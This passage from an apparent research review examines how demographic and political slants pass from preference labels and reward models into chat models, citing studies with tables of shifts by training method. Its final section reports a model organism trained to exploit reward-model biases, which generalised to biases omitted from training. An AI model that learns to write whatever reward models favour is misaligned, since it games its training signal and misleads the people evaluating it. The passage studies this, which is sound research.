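The same paper traces how a demographic slant passes through ordinary reward models into chat models. The task was to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns varied. Gaebler and colleagues corrupted the preference labels by switching each choice that went against the stereotype with a probability they set. The more labels they switched, the more often the resulting chat models recommended the stereotypical job. The models also recommended films along gender lines more often, although the training had covered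 only jobs.

A reward built from explicit criteria passed on little of this bias. Its criterion for discrimination measured whether a model treated comparable people differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward could not directly represent a preference for stereotypes even if the labels contained one. This is good evidence that the bias passed on depends on the form of the reward as well as on the annotators.

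In both experiments, the chat models learned by imitating the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set, which limits how far a preference can grow. If 1% of answers have a feature, only about 15% of sets of 16 answers contain it, so choosing the best of 16 can't raise its frequency above that. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that selecting high-reward answers made planted sexist, populist and militarist content more common, while PPO and DPO raised a planted keyword habit to nearly 100%.

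Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report less dramatic results in *Value Drifts*. They put pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through instruction tuning and then preference training. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Instruction tuning had the strongest effect. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chat model, made its answers on immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, made its answers 15 points more supportive. Both shifts matched the training data, since the relevant examples were mostly neutral in WildChat and mostly supportive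 in Alpaca. A model can therefore acquire a value slant during instruction tuning, before preference training begins.

Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed the rate of supportive answers by the following number of percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

A rise of 20 or 27 points seems too large to call minimal, as Bhatia and colleagues do. They are right that little in the data should cause a change, because the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in verbosity, tone and writing style.

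The PPO column may show a slant that no one deliberately introduced passing from a reward model to a chat model. Fulay and colleagues' ordinary reward models also leaned further left on climate change than on immigration. But this compares only two topics, and DPO on the same pairs shifted the model by only one point on climate change. To confirm the link, researchers would need to score opposing statements on each topic with the reward model used for PPO and check whether the score differences predict the changes in the chat model.

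Bhatia and colleagues also built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer always won, DPO made the small Llama model 53 points more supportive on immigration, while SimPO added 15 points and PPO none. When the opposing answer always won, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, a stance it had seldom taken before. This fits the formula, in which a low starting share limits a feature's growth unless β is small.

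The PPO result shows that a reward model trained on clearly opposed stances needn't change a chat model's values much. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. For DPO, they report that a smaller β kept the chat model closer to its starting point. This contradicts the formula for DPO's optimum, in which a smaller β allows larger changes. One possible reason is that DPO's first updates are proportional to β, so a short run with a small β may end long before reaching the optimum.

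Comparing this result with the finding that PPO increased lists and bold text can't show that values resist training more than style does, because the two studies used different starting models, data and settings. A fair test would train one chat model on a reward model that gives equal bonuses for a list and for a political position, then measure both features on prompts where either could appear. If the position appeared less often after training than the formula predicts, while lists appeared at least as often as predicted, something about values would be slowing the change.

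The size of the effect in commercial chat models also can't be inferred from planted slants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a shift in annotators' choices through the reward model and the KL-penalized optimum, much like the arithmetic above, and concludes that its size in actual systems "remains to be measured".

### One learned tendency behind many quirks

In the cases so far, each preference has had its own reward bonus and grown separately. A chat model might instead learn a general tendency to write whatever reward models favour, and apply it to many features at once.

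Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a model like this at Anthropic. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as liking numbers with unnecessary decimal places, a country's population in parentheses, film recommendations and reminders to vote. They then set aside five of the biases and used DPO to favour answers that exploited as many of the rest as possible.

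After DPO, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. If it had learned each quirk as a separate habit, training on decimal places and film recommendations shouldn't have affected the others. The researchers also found an internal feature that was active both when the model used several different quirks and when it processed the documents about reward-model biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. Its activity alone doesn't prove that it causes the quirks.

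Tics and slants could also share a source in a chat model's general tendency to write what reward models rate highly. A reward model might get its preference for lists from its annotators and its preference for one side of the family-leave debate from its base model. A chat model with this tendency would show both preferences, and reducing the tendency might weaken both, despite their different origins.

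In this experiment, however, the documents described what the quirks had in common. Ordinary preference training contains no such explanation, although text about reward-model biases is now on the web and could end up in pretraining data. Researchers could test for the tendency without such documents by training a chat model on a reward with several arbitrary bonuses and checking whether it also adopts other features that the reward model scores highly but that never appeared in training. If it adopted only the rewarded features, developers would have to trace and correct each preference separately.
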